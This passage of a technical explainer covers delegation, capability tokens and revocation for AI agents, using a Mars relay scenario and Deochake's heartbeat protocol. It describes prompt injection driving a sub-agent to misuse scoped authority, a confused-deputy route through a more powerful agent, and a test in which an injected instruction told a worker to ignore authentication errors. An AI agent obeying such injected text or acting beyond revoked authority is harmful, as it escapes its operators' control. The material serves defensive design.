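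The delegation token refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes. A thief therefore cannot attach the permission to a different agent, because that agent's token would have a different hash, and changing the hash in the delegation token would invalidate the user's signature.

This framework assumes a working internet connection, because services verify the tokens with the OpenID provider. An agent could skip the login exchange and present only its delegation token, but South and colleagues warn that this weakens assurance, particularly about freshness. They also describe a version based on verifiable credentials, which a service can check without relying on a single provider. This would suit B's relay better, but developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already handles well, such as renewing and withdrawing tokens.

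### Passing authority from one agent to another

An agent that divides a task may give part of its authority to sub-agents, which may do the same. The service at the end of the chain has to verify the whole path back to the original principal, because the last agent's claim is not sufficient proof. South's white paper describes two ways to narrow the authority at each step.

With token exchange, an agent asks an authorization server for a narrower token to give to its sub-agent. This keeps control in one place and makes it easier to withdraw authority, but every delegation needs a round trip to the server. If the server were on Earth, the survey agent could not delegate during a conjunction.

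The alternative is a token whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. Most such tokens are capabilities, which are credentials that identify a resource and grant permission to use it in certain ways. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a proposal from Accenture Labs, compares capabilities with access control lists using a grid that has a row for each resource and a column for each agent. A service with an access control list stores its row, which shows everyone who may use that resource. With capabilities, each agent carries its own column. A relay that used a list would need an update whenever the survey agent started a new sub-agent, whereas a sub-agent with a capability brings its permission with it.

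The idea is much older than today's AI agents. In 1999, *SPKI Certificate Theory*, by Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, described certificates whose main purpose is to authorize a key rather than name its owner. Under its rules, a chain of certificates grants only the permissions they all share, and only during the period when all of them are valid.

Macaroons, a later design for web and cloud services, use a keyed hash called an HMAC, which only someone with the right secret can compute. The issuer starts with a secret *k*, and each restriction adds another hash:

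*h*₀ = HMAC(*k*, token identifier)

*h*₁ = HMAC(*h*₀, first restriction)

*h*₂ = HMAC(*h*₁, second restriction)

An agent that receives *h*₁ can add a restriction by computing *h*₂. It cannot remove the first restriction, because that would require *h*₀, and nobody knows a practical way to recover *h*₀ from *h*₁. To check the token, the verifier starts from *k* and repeats the calculation. This is fast, but anyone who holds *k* can also create new tokens with no restrictions. That isn't a problem for a cloud company that checks its own tokens, but at Mars, A would have to give *k* to B's relay, and B could then forge A's grants.

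Biscuit tokens avoid this by using public-key signatures. A Biscuit token is a sequence of signed blocks, which contain facts, rules and checks in a small logic language (Kuri, 2025, *Vouchsafe*). A verifier can evaluate the blocks locally without a secret.

### The check, step by step

Formats differ in detail, but a verifier that receives a chain of signed grants can check it offline in roughly this order.

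1. *Find the root.* A key that the verifier already trusts must have signed the first grant. The verifier should also have a record of what it trusts that key to authorize.
2. *Test each signature.* Every grant names the public key of its recipient, and that same key must have signed the next grant. This is what joins the links together.
3. *Work out the scope.* The verifier confirms that each grant before the last allows further delegation, and then finds the permissions that all the grants have in common.
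4. *Compare the dates* with its own clock. The chain is valid from the latest start date in it to the earliest expiry date.
5. *Test the presenter.* The verifier sends a nonce, and the agent signs it with the private key that belongs to the last grant.

The rule behind steps 3 and 4 is that a chain grants at most the intersection of its links. If *R* is the set of actions for which the verifier trusts the root, and *S*₁ to *S*ₙ are the scopes of the grants, then

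authority of the chain = *R* ∩ *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ

The formula enforces attenuation because adding a grant can never enlarge the set. The verifier accepts a request only if the set contains everything requested.

Intersections are easy to compute when permissions are items on a list. For other constraints, Subramanian and Sengupta note that deciding whether one is narrower than another depends on the subject matter. In their example of a holiday booking, a coordinating agent with a budget of $5,000 gives a flight agent $1,500, and a computer can easily compare the two amounts. To check whether "the area around the drill site" lies inside "the northern basin", a computer would need both as coordinates on the same map.

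Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, a conceptual proposal, writes the whole check as a function:

Verify(*C*, *π*, *Δ*, *P*, *S*) → true or false

Here *C* is the set of credentials the agent presents, *π* is the proof that the agent controls its keys, *Δ* is the chain of grants, *P* is the verifier's policy, and *S* is the revocation status of the credentials and grants. The relay can get *C*, *π* and *Δ* from the agent and can store *P* before launch. Only *S* needs continuing updates from the issuer, and the relay's copy gets older during a blackout.

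### Three links at Mars

In the Mars example, B's relay stores agency A's key with a list of the services A has bought. A signs a grant to the survey agent, which signs a grant to one of its sub-agents. A two-week blackout begins on April 12.

| Link | Relay permissions | Driving permissions | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's stored entry for A's key | Images, radar data, health reports | None | January 1 to December 31 |
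| A's grant to the survey agent | Images, radar data, health reports, priority slots | Sectors 1 to 6 | March 1 to August 31 |
| Survey agent's grant to the sub-agent | Images, health reports | Sector 2 | April 10 to 30 |

On April 15, the sub-agent asks the relay to send a batch of images. The relay finds A's key in its memory, confirms A's signature on the first grant and the survey agent's signature on the second, and computes the relay permissions that the three links have in common:

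{images, radar data, health reports} ∩ {images, radar data, health reports, priority slots} ∩ {images, health reports} = {images, health reports}

The date falls between April 10 and 30, and the sub-agent signs the relay's nonce correctly, so the relay accepts the images without contacting Earth. The resulting permissions don't include priority slots because A never bought them from B, even though A listed them in its grant.

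The same chain of two grants can authorize different actions on different machines. The relay will not approve any driving, because B's entry for A covers only relay services. The rover's motor controller belongs to A and accepts A's key for driving, so it allows the sub-agent to drive in sector 2.

Suppose the sub-agent tries to send radar data, which the survey agent may send but did not pass on. If the sub-agent adds "radar data" to its own grant, the survey agent's signature no longer matches. If it presents only A's grant to the survey agent, it fails because it cannot sign the nonce with the survey agent's private key. If it is allowed to delegate, it could also start a helper program that has its own key and sign a new grant that allows the helper to send images and radar data. Every signature in this chain is genuine. But the relay permits only what every grant in the chain allows,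 and the sub-agent's own grant does not include radar data, so the relay would carry the helper's images and refuse the radar data. A stricter relay could reject the whole chain because the helper's grant allows more than the one before it.

### Vouchsafe

Vouchsafe, which Kuri built for disaster zones, damaged networks and places under censorship, takes offline checking furthest. Its verdict depends only on the signed tokens the verifier holds, the roots it trusts, and the scope of the request, so two verifiers with the same tokens and roots must reach the same answer for the same request. An investigator can also rerun an old decision from the recorded tokens and settings.

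Each token contains its issuer's public key and self-certifying identifier. An *attestation* states a fact, and a *vouch* endorses another token for a list of purposes. A third kind of token withdraws an earlier statement, and a fourth retires an identity. The verifier discards tokens that have invalid signatures or that their issuers have withdrawn. It then searches for a path of vouches from a trusted root to the token it is checking, and computes the scope of that path by intersection, as above.

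A single path must cover the whole request, because Vouchsafe never combines the scopes of different paths. If one path covers images and another covers radar data, a request for both fails, although two separate requests would pass.

Every vouch contains the hash of the exact token it endorses, so nobody can substitute another token later. Two tokens also cannot endorse each other, because a token's hash cannot be known before the token exists. The parties must therefore sign in a fixed order. For a path back to A, the sub-agent would first make its statement, then the survey agent would vouch for that statement, and then A would vouch for the survey agent's vouch. They could do this before the blackout, but if the survey agent started a new sub-agent on April 15, A could not endorse the new vouch until contact resumed. The chain in the previous example does not have this problem, because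 A names the survey agent's key in advance and the agent can sign new grants at any time.

B could avoid this by listing the survey agent itself as a trusted root, limited to the services that A has bought. The relay would then rely on B's list instead of A's signature to connect the agent to A.

Kuri acknowledges several other limits. Scopes are plain text labels, so sectors 1 to 6 would need six labels. The core design does not use a clock, although an application with a reliable one can remove expired tokens before the check. Someone who withholds a notice of withdrawal can keep old authority in use but cannot expand it. The evaluation covers statements, not whoever presents them, so the relay would still have to send a nonce. The evidence for Vouchsafe is a formal model, a security analysis and a JavaScript implementation that runs in ordinary web browsers.

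### Permissions written before the event

An offline check can enforce a scope exactly even when the scope suits the task poorly. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent work, observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority. The agent may discover a resource or choose another tool only after seeing its first results. On April 17, say, the sub-agent finds a seam of ice that runs from sector 2 into sector 3. Its grant stops it at the boundary, even though A would have let it continue. A broader grant would have let the sub-agent follow the seam, but it would also have let a faulty agent do more.

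Delegation offers a partial solution. The survey agent holds authority for sectors 1 to 6, so it can sign a new grant for sector 3 within minutes. A can therefore give broad authority to one well-tested agent, which issues small, short-lived grants as needed. But A then depends on the survey agent's judgment, which nobody on Earth can correct during the blackout. And if the ice continues into sector 7, the survey agent has no authority for that sector to pass on.

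An agent can also look for a different plan. Zhou and Zhang suggest that it should compare the plans that would achieve the goal well enough and choose one that its current grant permits. In their example, an agent that has to write a report can process the records locally or send a larger dataset to an outside service. If both give an adequate report, the agent doesn't need permission to disclose the data. The sub-agent might likewise photograph the seam from inside sector 2. If the grant permits no adequate plan, the agent should ask for more authority, and at Mars it would have to wait for a reply.

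It helps to separate reversible steps from irreversible ones. In Subramanian and Sengupta's holiday example, the agents first receive tokens that let them hold seats and hotel rooms but not pay for them. Once the user approves the complete plan, the coordinating agent withdraws those tokens and issues new ones that allow payment. A could likewise permit driving and photography during the blackout and leave drilling until later, or sign rules in advance for situations it can foresee.

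### What a signed scope leaves open

Suppose A's scientists instruct the survey agent to "image anything of interest but stay off sensitive ground." A's signature proves that A issued this instruction, but it doesn't define which ground is sensitive, so the relay and the rover might interpret the words differently. South and colleagues give "sensitive data" and "private emails" as similar examples, and conclude that natural language is too unreliable to be the only control on an agent.

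One proposal is for a language model to translate an instruction into precise rules, which a person reviews and conventional software enforces. For example, a user might allow an agent to work in the folders about "projectAlpha" but not in any financial folders. The model would list the permitted folders and explicitly deny access to "financials2023", and the user would correct the list if necessary. At Mars, "sensitive ground" would be translated into a set of map coordinates before A signed the grant.

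This works better for resources, which people can list, than for open-ended tasks such as "carry out a useful survey." The translation can also be wrong, and a reviewer may miss the mistake, especially in a long policy. Once A has signed the policy, every verifier will enforce the mistake. Rules also become outdated when new resources appear.

A credential can omit part of a correct rule. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send a certain summary to Alice, and the written policy records both the content and the recipient. But the credential only grants permission to send mail, so the mail server would validate it correctly and still deliver any message to anyone. Zhou and Zhang therefore require that every effect the system's credentials and checks together allow is also allowed by the approved policy. If A wants the sub-agent's images to go only to A's own ground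 station, a credential for "relay images" is too broad. Either the credential must also specify the destination, or another component must enforce it before the request reaches the relay.

### Misuse of authority that is properly held

An agent can also do harm within its scope. The sub-agent could fill the relay's memory with thousands of useless pictures. It could also hide radar data inside an image file, and the relay would carry the file unless it inspected the contents. Prompt injection could cause either, and the chain of grants would still pass every check.

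South and colleagues reply that resource limits contain the damage, whatever caused the agent to misbehave. This is the main practical reason for small grants. As long as the verifiers work properly, a hijacked sub-agent can use the authority in the example only to waste relay capacity and drive badly in sector 2. Subramanian and Sengupta add that private keys should stay in a separate module, outside the text that the language model reads, so that an injected instruction cannot make the model reveal them. This keeps an attacker from taking the key elsewhere, but a hijacked agent can still use the module to sign requests that the module's rules allow.

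Narrow grants help less if a more powerful agent can be persuaded to act for a weaker one. The sub-agent is not allowed to send radar data, but it can ask the survey agent to send it. If the survey agent agrees, the relay receives a request with a valid grant from A. Security engineers call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source that has the authority to make it. An agent can look up a permitted recipient's address in a trusted directory, but a request in a document to copy in someone else does not make that person a permitted recipient. By the same reasoning, the survey agent should treat the sub-agent's request as information and check what the sub-agent itself may send. B's relay cannot observe this check because it happens inside the survey agent.

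## Revocation: withdrawing authority from an agent that cannot be reached

On the third day of the blackout in the Mars example, the faulty sub-agent still passes every check described so far, although agency A revoked its grant two days earlier. South describes revocation as largely unsolved for tokens that agents narrow and pass on offline, because no clear mechanism carries a withdrawal down the chain. Subramanian and Sengupta consider revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" if the receiver checks the token without contacting anyone.

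### Why the relay cannot always be right

Better cryptography would not help the relay, because the problem is missing information. The argument has three premises:

1. A verifier decides by applying its rules to what it holds, namely its stored data, the messages it has received and the reading of its clock.
2. A revocation that has not arrived changes none of these.
3. The verifier must either accept or refuse each request. (Waiting for news is a refusal for the time being.)

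By the third day, A may have revoked the grant or left it in force. The relay has the same information in both cases, so its rules give the same result. If they accept the grant, the relay will accept withdrawn authority when A has revoked it, and if they refuse the grant, the relay will refuse valid authority when A has not. A relay that chooses at random will make each mistake some of the time.

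B's relay can sensibly monitor the sub-agent and refuse it for sending thousands of useless pictures, but the relay is then acting on its own judgment of the fault. It would still miss a revocation that A made for a reason nobody could observe from Mars, such as the end of a contract.

Only the relay's clock changes without a message from outside, so a rule can use it to accept a grant for an hour after the last confirmation that the grant is still valid, and refuse it afterwards. Under this rule the relay will still sometimes accept a revoked grant or refuse a valid one, but A can decide beforehand how long each kind of mistake may last.

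The issuer is equally uncertain. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, consider revocations sent through intermediate servers to gateways, the verifiers that control access to an agent's tools. They prove that the issuer cannot tell from the servers' confirmations whether every gateway applied the revocation or one never received it. They also note that, without assumptions about timing, no protocol can guarantee that an unreachable gateway receives new information.

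### A second channel, a local authority or an off switch

The second premise no longer applies if the revocation can reach the verifier by another route. *Distributed Attestation Revocation in Self-Sovereign Identity* (Chotkan, Decouchant and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a system in which devices pass signed lists of revocations to their neighbors. Each device stores the lists and checks credentials against them offline, so it needs only occasional contact with any other device that has received the revocation. In a simulation, 340,000 revocations reached 100,000 devices in at most 160 seconds. A test on real and emulated phones was slower, taking up to 1,066 seconds to send a million revocations to three receivers, mostly because of lost packets.

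This helps a phone that has lost the internet but can still reach other phones. It doesn't help B's relay at conjunction, because the lander and the rovers are also cut off and have the same outdated list. A second channel is possible in principle, but it would require another relay spacecraft, far to one side of the Sun, to pass messages around it.

A revocation can also be delivered without taking effect. Liu and colleagues set up eight gateways on cloud computers, with two servers that each forwarded revocations to four of them. They then blocked one server's path to its gateways. That server confirmed and stored every revocation, but its gateways still let through all 112 calls assigned to them. These were about half of the test's 225 calls because half the gateways were cut off, so the share does not estimate how often this happens in practice. In another test, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini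 chose its own calls. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 further calls, and all of them failed. Without enforcement, it made 344, of which 145 changed files or a database. Agency A should therefore wait for confirmation from the component that refuses requests, not only from the antenna that received the message.

Revocation can still work during a network partition if a local authority on the agent's side has the power to revoke. *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser, Büscher and colleagues, 2017) describes a network in which a leader issues a new secret key at fixed intervals. To get the next key, a device must prove that it has the current one. If an attacker takes a device away to open it up, the device misses a key and the network shuts it out. If part of the network loses its leader, the devices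 there elect a new one, which continues issuing keys.

The elected leader hears no more from the operator than any other device in its group, but it can enforce this rule because it can detect absence locally. Similarly, A could authorize the survey agent to withdraw a sub-agent's grant if it observes a fault, and this might well catch the faulty rover. But the survey agent could not learn of A's own revocation either, and A would depend on an authority it cannot revoke during the blackout.

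Cutting the power stops an agent whatever its credentials allow. A crew can do this to a drone that has landed nearby, but nobody can do it to an agent at Mars, and a remote off switch depends on the same radio link as a revocation. The remaining option is a switch that triggers when messages stop arriving. Researchers have studied such switches for V2X, the radio messages that vehicles exchange with one another and with roadside equipment. In a scheme called self-revocation, a protected chip holds the car's credentials and deletes them when an authority sends an order. In some versions, the chip also deletes them when regular keep-alive messages, or heartbeats, stop arriving.

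Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials*, point out that an attacker could defeat earlier versions by blocking the orders while letting the keep-alive messages through. *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) suggests placing the orders inside the heartbeats, so that blocking one blocks both. Scopelliti and colleagues' own design has a machine-checked proof of the longest time a revocation can take, even though the chip has no trusted clock and relies on timestamps from the road authority. On a rover, though, a switch of this kind would also act on the silence of a conjunction and delete the credentials of a healthy agent. (Whether a machine can safely stop at that moment is a separate question.)

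### What each method costs when contact fails

Revocation by expiry requires the least work from a verifier, but a withdrawn credential keeps working until it expires. According to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), a car that loads a week's worth of certificates at a time can keep using them for up to seven days after the authority has blocked it. If the manufacturer loads three years' worth in advance, expiry is no longer a workable way to revoke them.

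A lease is a fixed-term grant that its holder renews by contacting a coordinating service before it expires. The service keeps the record, so a third party must ask it whether the lease is still valid. Leases work well inside a data center but poorly for B's relay, which would need to reach A's lease service on Earth.

With a status list, the issuer regularly publishes which credentials it has withdrawn, and the verifier checks each credential against its latest copy. Long lists take time to distribute. The 340,000 revocations in Chotkan and colleagues' simulation occupy about 11 megabytes. *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020) notes that delivering a full list to a car can take longer than the trip, given an average daily commute of 46 minutes. Subramanian and Sengupta mention a more compact alternative,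 the cryptographic accumulator, which condenses all valid tokens into one published value, though the verifier still has to obtain the current value.

| Method | What the verifier does | Exposure window | When contact fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live query | Asks the issuer about each request | Little more than the time a query takes | It must refuse every request or accept it unchecked |
| Expiry | Compares the date with its clock | The time left on the credential | Agents work until the date and then stop |
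| Lease | Asks the service that keeps the lease | The time left on the lease | Holders cannot renew, and the verifier cannot ask |
| Status list | Searches its stored copy | The maximum age it accepts for the list, plus delivery time | Revocations stop arriving, and at the maximum age it refuses everyone |
| Heartbeat | Checks the age of a signed message | The maximum age of a heartbeat, plus one interval | Agents stop when their last heartbeat is too old |

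A verifier with an old status list can avoid refusing everyone by setting no maximum age for the list, but then the exposure window lasts as long as the partition. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol proposal, sets a maximum age for each piece of evidence, based partly on the transaction's risk. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), on agents that change computer infrastructure, requires the component that carries out their actions to refuse high-consequence ones whenever it cannot get fresh revocation data. It also limits how long that component may keep old data and records which version each decision was based on. B's relay could likewise accept two-week-old evidence for carrying pictures but require evidence from the past hour before letting an agent buy extra relay time.

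South suggests credentials that allow a fixed number of operations, because a fast agent can do a great deal before even a short-lived token expires. If the sub-agent's grant covers 200 images, A can lose at most 200 images' worth of relay time to a late revocation, however long the blackout lasts. The relay can count the images without a clock or a link to Earth.

None of these methods reverses what an agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang observe that how much a revocation can prevent depends on how far the operation has progressed. If the revocation arrives while the images are still in the relay's memory, the relay can delete them, but once a recipient has them, revoking the sub-agent's access cannot retrieve them.

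### Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, May 2026) develops the heartbeat into a full protocol for AI agents. It is a preprint by a single author at SentinelOne, a security company. In its motivating example, a coding assistant launches 50 sub-agents and then starts producing faulty code. The operator stops the assistant, but the sub-agents hold one-hour tokens and keep installing the faulty code until the tokens expire.

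In Deochake's protocol, the parent agent signs a heartbeat every few seconds, and each of its sub-agents must attach a recent one when authenticating to a service. If the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop and the sub-agents' requests soon start to fail. Nobody has to send a revocation to the sub-agents or the verifiers.

**Keys.** Every agent has three kinds of key:

- An identity key pair, with which it signs its own requests.
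- A heartbeat key pair, used only for heartbeats. The private half, *hsk*, should stay in protected hardware. Verifiers store the public half, *hpk*, before any partition begins.
- A child derivation key, from which it computes the identity keys of its children.

The parent gives each child a credential with the child's name, its public key and a hash that connects the child to this parent:

binding = H(*hpk* || child's name)

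Since the parent computes its children's private keys, it can also sign as any of them. A child's signature therefore does not prove whether the child or its parent made a request.

**The heartbeat.** The protocol divides time into intervals of length Δh and numbers them. The number of the current interval, called the epoch, is the time *t* divided by Δh and rounded down. In each interval, the parent signs a hash of its public heartbeat key and the epoch:

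*σ*ₕ = Sign(*hsk*, H(*hpk* || epoch))

The complete message is about 168 bytes. It is the same for all children, so a parent with a thousand children signs no more often than a parent with one.

**The child's proof.** When a child contacts a verifier, the verifier sends a nonce *c*. The child signs the nonce together with its latest heartbeat:

*σ*꜀ = Sign(child's private key, *c* || epoch || *σ*ₕ)

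It then sends its credential, the epoch and both signatures.

**The verifier's checks.** The verifier accepts the child only if all four of these succeed:

1. The heartbeat is recent. The current epoch minus the heartbeat's epoch must be no greater than W_max/Δh, where W_max is the maximum age that the verifier allows.
2. The parent's stored public key matches the heartbeat's signature.
3. The hash of that key and the child's name equals the binding in the credential.
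4. The public key in the credential matches the child's signature on the nonce.

These checks need no connection to the parent or to any central server, but none of them tests who issued the credential. Because the binding consists of public values, an attacker who overheard a heartbeat could invent a name, add a new key and pass all four checks. In Deochake's version for OAuth, the service prevents this by first checking the ordinary signature on the token. Any other version would need the same step.

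**The bound.** After the parent stops, its children can keep their access for at most

W_max + Δh + ε

where ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the verifier's. With the recommended interval of 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds, suppose that the parent signs a heartbeat at second 100, in epoch 10, and stops immediately afterwards. The verifier accepts that heartbeat through epoch 13, which ends at second 140, so the children have 40 seconds. If the parent stops at second 109, just before its next heartbeat was due, they have only 31. If the verifier's clock is one second slow, the limit rises from 40 seconds to 41.

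Revoking a single child is harder. Deochake proposes that the parent stop sending heartbeats to that child while its siblings continue as before. But the siblings use exactly the same heartbeat, so the excluded child could overhear it or get a copy from one of them. A parent that wants to cut off one child reliably would need a separate heartbeat key for each. (A child may also have authority from several parents, and *VERA* (2026) addresses the withdrawal of one such grant without the others.)

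### What the tests found

With the recommended settings, the last successful request came 39.2 seconds after the parent stopped, within the 40-second bound. With two-second intervals, it came after 7.8 seconds, within the 8-second bound. In a test with three levels of agents, the verifier refused the lowest agent only after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second bound, but the preprint counts this as a pass.

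Deochake also tested five workers that used the language model GPT-4o-mini to choose their actions. After the parent stopped, they made 48 more tool calls over 11.9 seconds and then no more, which was within the 20-second bound. Workers with one-hour OAuth tokens made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds before the measurement ended. The heartbeat ended the workers' access sooner but did not slow them down, since the pace was about four calls a second in both cases. At that pace, the OAuth workers would have made about 14,000 calls before their tokens expired.

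One worker received an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. With only guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, it made 20 calls after its parent was shut down. With heartbeats, all ten of its attempts failed because the services it called did the checking. In a hierarchy of 49 agents, stopping the top one ended the other 48 agents' access within 16 seconds. The checks added 0.71 percent to the time five typical tasks took.

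Deochake reports that the exposure window is 90 times shorter than with OAuth. This figure is 3,600 seconds divided by 40, so a token that expires after 40 seconds would do just as well by this measure. But the issuer would then have to sign a new token for every agent every 40 seconds, whereas one heartbeat serves all the children of a parent. The protocol's real advantage is therefore that it allows very short expiry times with less work.

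The drawback is that healthy agents lose access when heartbeats go missing. Deochake simulated 100 children with the recommended settings and random losses. When 1 percent of heartbeats were lost, verifiers wrongly refused 0.01 percent of requests. At 10 percent loss they refused 0.15 percent, and at 30 percent loss 1.24 percent. A child loses access only after missing four heartbeats in a row. At 10 percent loss, the chance of four independent misses is 0.01 percent, which is lower than the simulated refusal rate. Sending every heartbeat by two routes reduced the refusal rate at 10 percent loss to 0.01 percent.

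In another simulation, where agents passed heartbeats to one another, the number of neighbors mattered more than the losses. When each agent forwarded to three others, about 11 percent of the agents were in groups that no heartbeat reached. When each forwarded to five, the whole network received them. But jamming and blackouts remove all heartbeats at once rather than at random, and after 40 seconds without one, every agent in Deochake's recommended setup would stop.

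The guarantee also depends on someone being able to stop the parent. Deochake's protocol doesn't detect misbehavior, so the time it takes people or monitoring software to notice a problem must be added to the exposure window. If an attacker steals the parent's heartbeat key, stopping the parent does not help, because the attacker can sign new heartbeats. Verifiers must then be told to drop the stolen key, and that message cannot get through a partition. Zhu and Wang credit the protocol with extending revocation down a hierarchy of agents, subject to its assumptions about timing and keys. The proofs are pen-and-paper, and Deochake ran the benchmarks on a single workstation.

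### The verifier's clock

Heartbeats don't require a live connection, but they do require a reasonably accurate clock. In Deochake's tests, a verifier whose clock was 30 seconds slow accepted the children of a stopped parent for 70 seconds instead of 40. At 45 seconds slow, it accepted them for 80. A fast clock makes heartbeats look older than they are, so the verifier starts to refuse healthy agents.

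An uncorrected quartz clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, or 24 seconds in a two-week blackout. That is nearly as long as the recommended maximum age of a heartbeat, so a verifier using that limit would have to correct its clock during the blackout. An attacker who can set the clock back can keep old heartbeats valid indefinitely.

For verifiers without a dependable clock, Deochake tested a version that numbers the heartbeats. The verifier stores the highest number it has accepted and accepts only a higher one, at most *k* steps ahead. With *k* = 3 and ten-second intervals, Deochake gives the exposure window as 30 seconds if messages arrive in order. But the numbers record order, not elapsed time, so if the highest number a verifier has accepted is 7 and nothing further arrives, a child that has saved heartbeat 8 can use it a week later. The numbered version limits exposure only while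 newer heartbeats keep reaching the verifier, which may not happen during a partition.

### Heartbeats sent from Earth

For the survey agent, the obvious parent is agency A, because A is the party that may want to withdraw the grant. A would send its heartbeats from Earth, and they would take 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars. If the maximum age were 30 seconds, B's relay would reject every one.

How large W_max has to be depends on the one-way delay *d*, the longest gap in the link *g*, and the interval between heartbeats *h*, which is Deochake's Δh. In the worst case, the last heartbeat to get through left Earth almost a full interval before the link closed. The link then stays closed for *g*. If A sends a new heartbeat the moment it reopens, that heartbeat takes another *d* to arrive, and by then the newest one at Mars is *h* + *g* + *d* old. To avoid refusing a healthy agent, the verifier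 needs

W_max ≥ *d* + *g* + *h*

(Deochake's rounding to whole intervals allows up to one interval more, which makes little difference here.)

In an ordinary week at the greatest distance, *d* is 22 minutes and *g* is 41 minutes. With a heartbeat every ten seconds, W_max must be at least 63 minutes and 10 seconds. The first two terms total 63 minutes, which is why the one-hour token in the Mars example expired three minutes too early. A's withdrawal would take full effect a little over an hour after A stopped sending heartbeats. An explicit revocation message would arrive in 22 minutes if the link were open, so A should send one too, with the missing heartbeats as a backup in case it gets lost. Ten-second intervals are wasteful at this distance. A heartbeat every five minutes would lengthen the exposure window by only about ten minutes and cut the traffic from 16.8 bytes a second to about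 half a byte.

In the two-week blackout, *g* is 14 days, so W_max must be slightly more than 14 days. A knows the date of the conjunction and could tell the relay in advance to switch from the shorter limit to the longer one. But if A then revokes the faulty sub-agent's grant on the first day, the relay will keep accepting the grant until about the time commands resume. If B's engineers leave the limit at 63 minutes, the relay will refuse both rovers about an hour into the blackout. The heartbeat limit makes the choice between these errors explicit and quantifies it, but no setting avoids both.

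### Heartbeats signed in advance

Deochake includes an option for planned disconnections, in which the parent signs heartbeats for future intervals and hands them over beforehand. For the conjunction, A would need 120,960 heartbeats at ten-second intervals (about 20 megabytes) or 4,032 at five-minute intervals (about 0.7 megabytes). The relay could keep a short maximum age, because each heartbeat becomes usable only when its interval arrives.

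This keeps healthy rovers working, but A gives up the ability to revoke. If A wants to withdraw a grant on the first day, the remaining 13 days of heartbeats are already at Mars, and the faulty sub-agent can present them one after another. The exposure window is then as long as the supply, whatever the maximum age. A car loaded with three years of certificates has the same problem. Deochake therefore recommends a supply that lasts only a small multiple of W_max, which is a few minutes at the standard settings.

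A could divide the supply by task, for example by signing two weeks of heartbeats for sending health reports and three days' worth for driving. The rover would then lose the power to drive on the fourth day, whether or not A had revoked its grant.

### Heartbeats from a parent at Mars

The survey agent could instead sign the heartbeats for its two sub-agents. They travel from the lander to the rovers in a fraction of a second, and each rover passes its latest heartbeat to the relay with its request. The relay needs only the survey agent's public heartbeat key, which A can supply before the blackout. W_max can be 30 seconds while the rovers stay in radio range of the lander, but a rover that regularly drives behind a ridge might need ten minutes. If the survey agent notices a faulty rover, it can stop that rover's access almost at once, as long as each rover has its own heartbeat key.

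A gives up direct control in exchange. Even if people on Earth can see that a rover is faulty, they cannot tell the survey agent to stop its heartbeats. Revocation depends on the survey agent noticing the same fault and reacting as A would. It may do neither if the fault is subtle or if the rover has sent it misleading reports.

The survey agent's authority still comes from A, and the relay can require a heartbeat for that link too. This heartbeat has to come from Earth, so it needs a maximum age of 14 days. The rovers' exposure windows would then be short for revocations by the survey agent and long for revocations by A. Deochake's protocol relies on an operator to shut down a parent that goes wrong, which nobody can do at Mars. A faulty or hijacked survey agent could therefore keep signing heartbeats for both rovers until its own authority ran out. A could move the heartbeat key from the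 survey agent to a simple monitor on the lander, which would stop signing if, for example, a rover left its permitted sector, but the monitor would catch only the faults A thought of before the blackout.

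## Keys and certificates across space networks

Heartbeats and chains of grants are useful to B's relay only if it holds the right public keys. In the Mars example, B's engineers loaded agency A's root key before launch because A was already a customer. But a relay may work for fifteen years, and many of the agents that contact it will belong to organizations that signed up after launch. The relay needs a way to check their keys and to find out which keys their owners have withdrawn.

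### Keys loaded before launch

Most operators avoid this problem by letting a spacecraft talk only to its own ground stations. Before launch, they load symmetric secret keys, meaning that both ends use the same key to protect and check messages. In *Efficient PKI Design for Secure Communication and Collaboration in Space Networks*, a paper for the European Space Agency's 2025 security conference, Koisser, Schwarzkopf and colleagues call this the predominant practice.

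It becomes unmanageable when many spacecraft need to talk to one another. Each of *n* spacecraft needs a separate key for each of the *n* − 1 others, and two spacecraft share each key, so the total is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

If every pair of spacecraft shares its own secret key, ten spacecraft need 45 keys, a hundred need 4,950, and 6,200 need about 19.2 million. This growth is quadratic, not exponential as Koisser and colleagues call it. Adding a 6,201st satellite would require 6,200 new keys, and its operator would have to send a different one to each satellite already in orbit. A single network-wide key would avoid this, but anyone who stole it from one satellite could impersonate all of them.

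A relay that deals separately with twenty customers needs only twenty symmetric keys, which is manageable. If each customer has five agents and all the agents also deal with one another, they need 4,950 keys among themselves, many of them shared by competitors. Symmetric keys also can't be used to prove to an outsider who wrote a message, because either holder could have written it.

Some satellites can accept a new key in orbit if a second, closely guarded key authenticates the change. Others have no way to replace a key. The Iridium satellite phone network stores its users' keys on SIM cards, and Smailes and colleagues report that changing a key requires rewriting or replacing the card. They also cite the weather satellites GK-2A and COMS-1 as examples of what can go wrong when outsiders obtain or work out a key.

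*Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems*, a preprint by Yasmin, Esteves-Verissimo and Shoker (2026), reports that satellites that use certificates typically carry their own and sometimes a few root certificates. A satellite sends any unfamiliar certificate to the ground for checking, either when it next passes over an approved ground station or through a relay satellite in a higher orbit. Relying on the ground for these checks is tolerable near Earth but not at Mars.

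### The dispute over ordinary certificates

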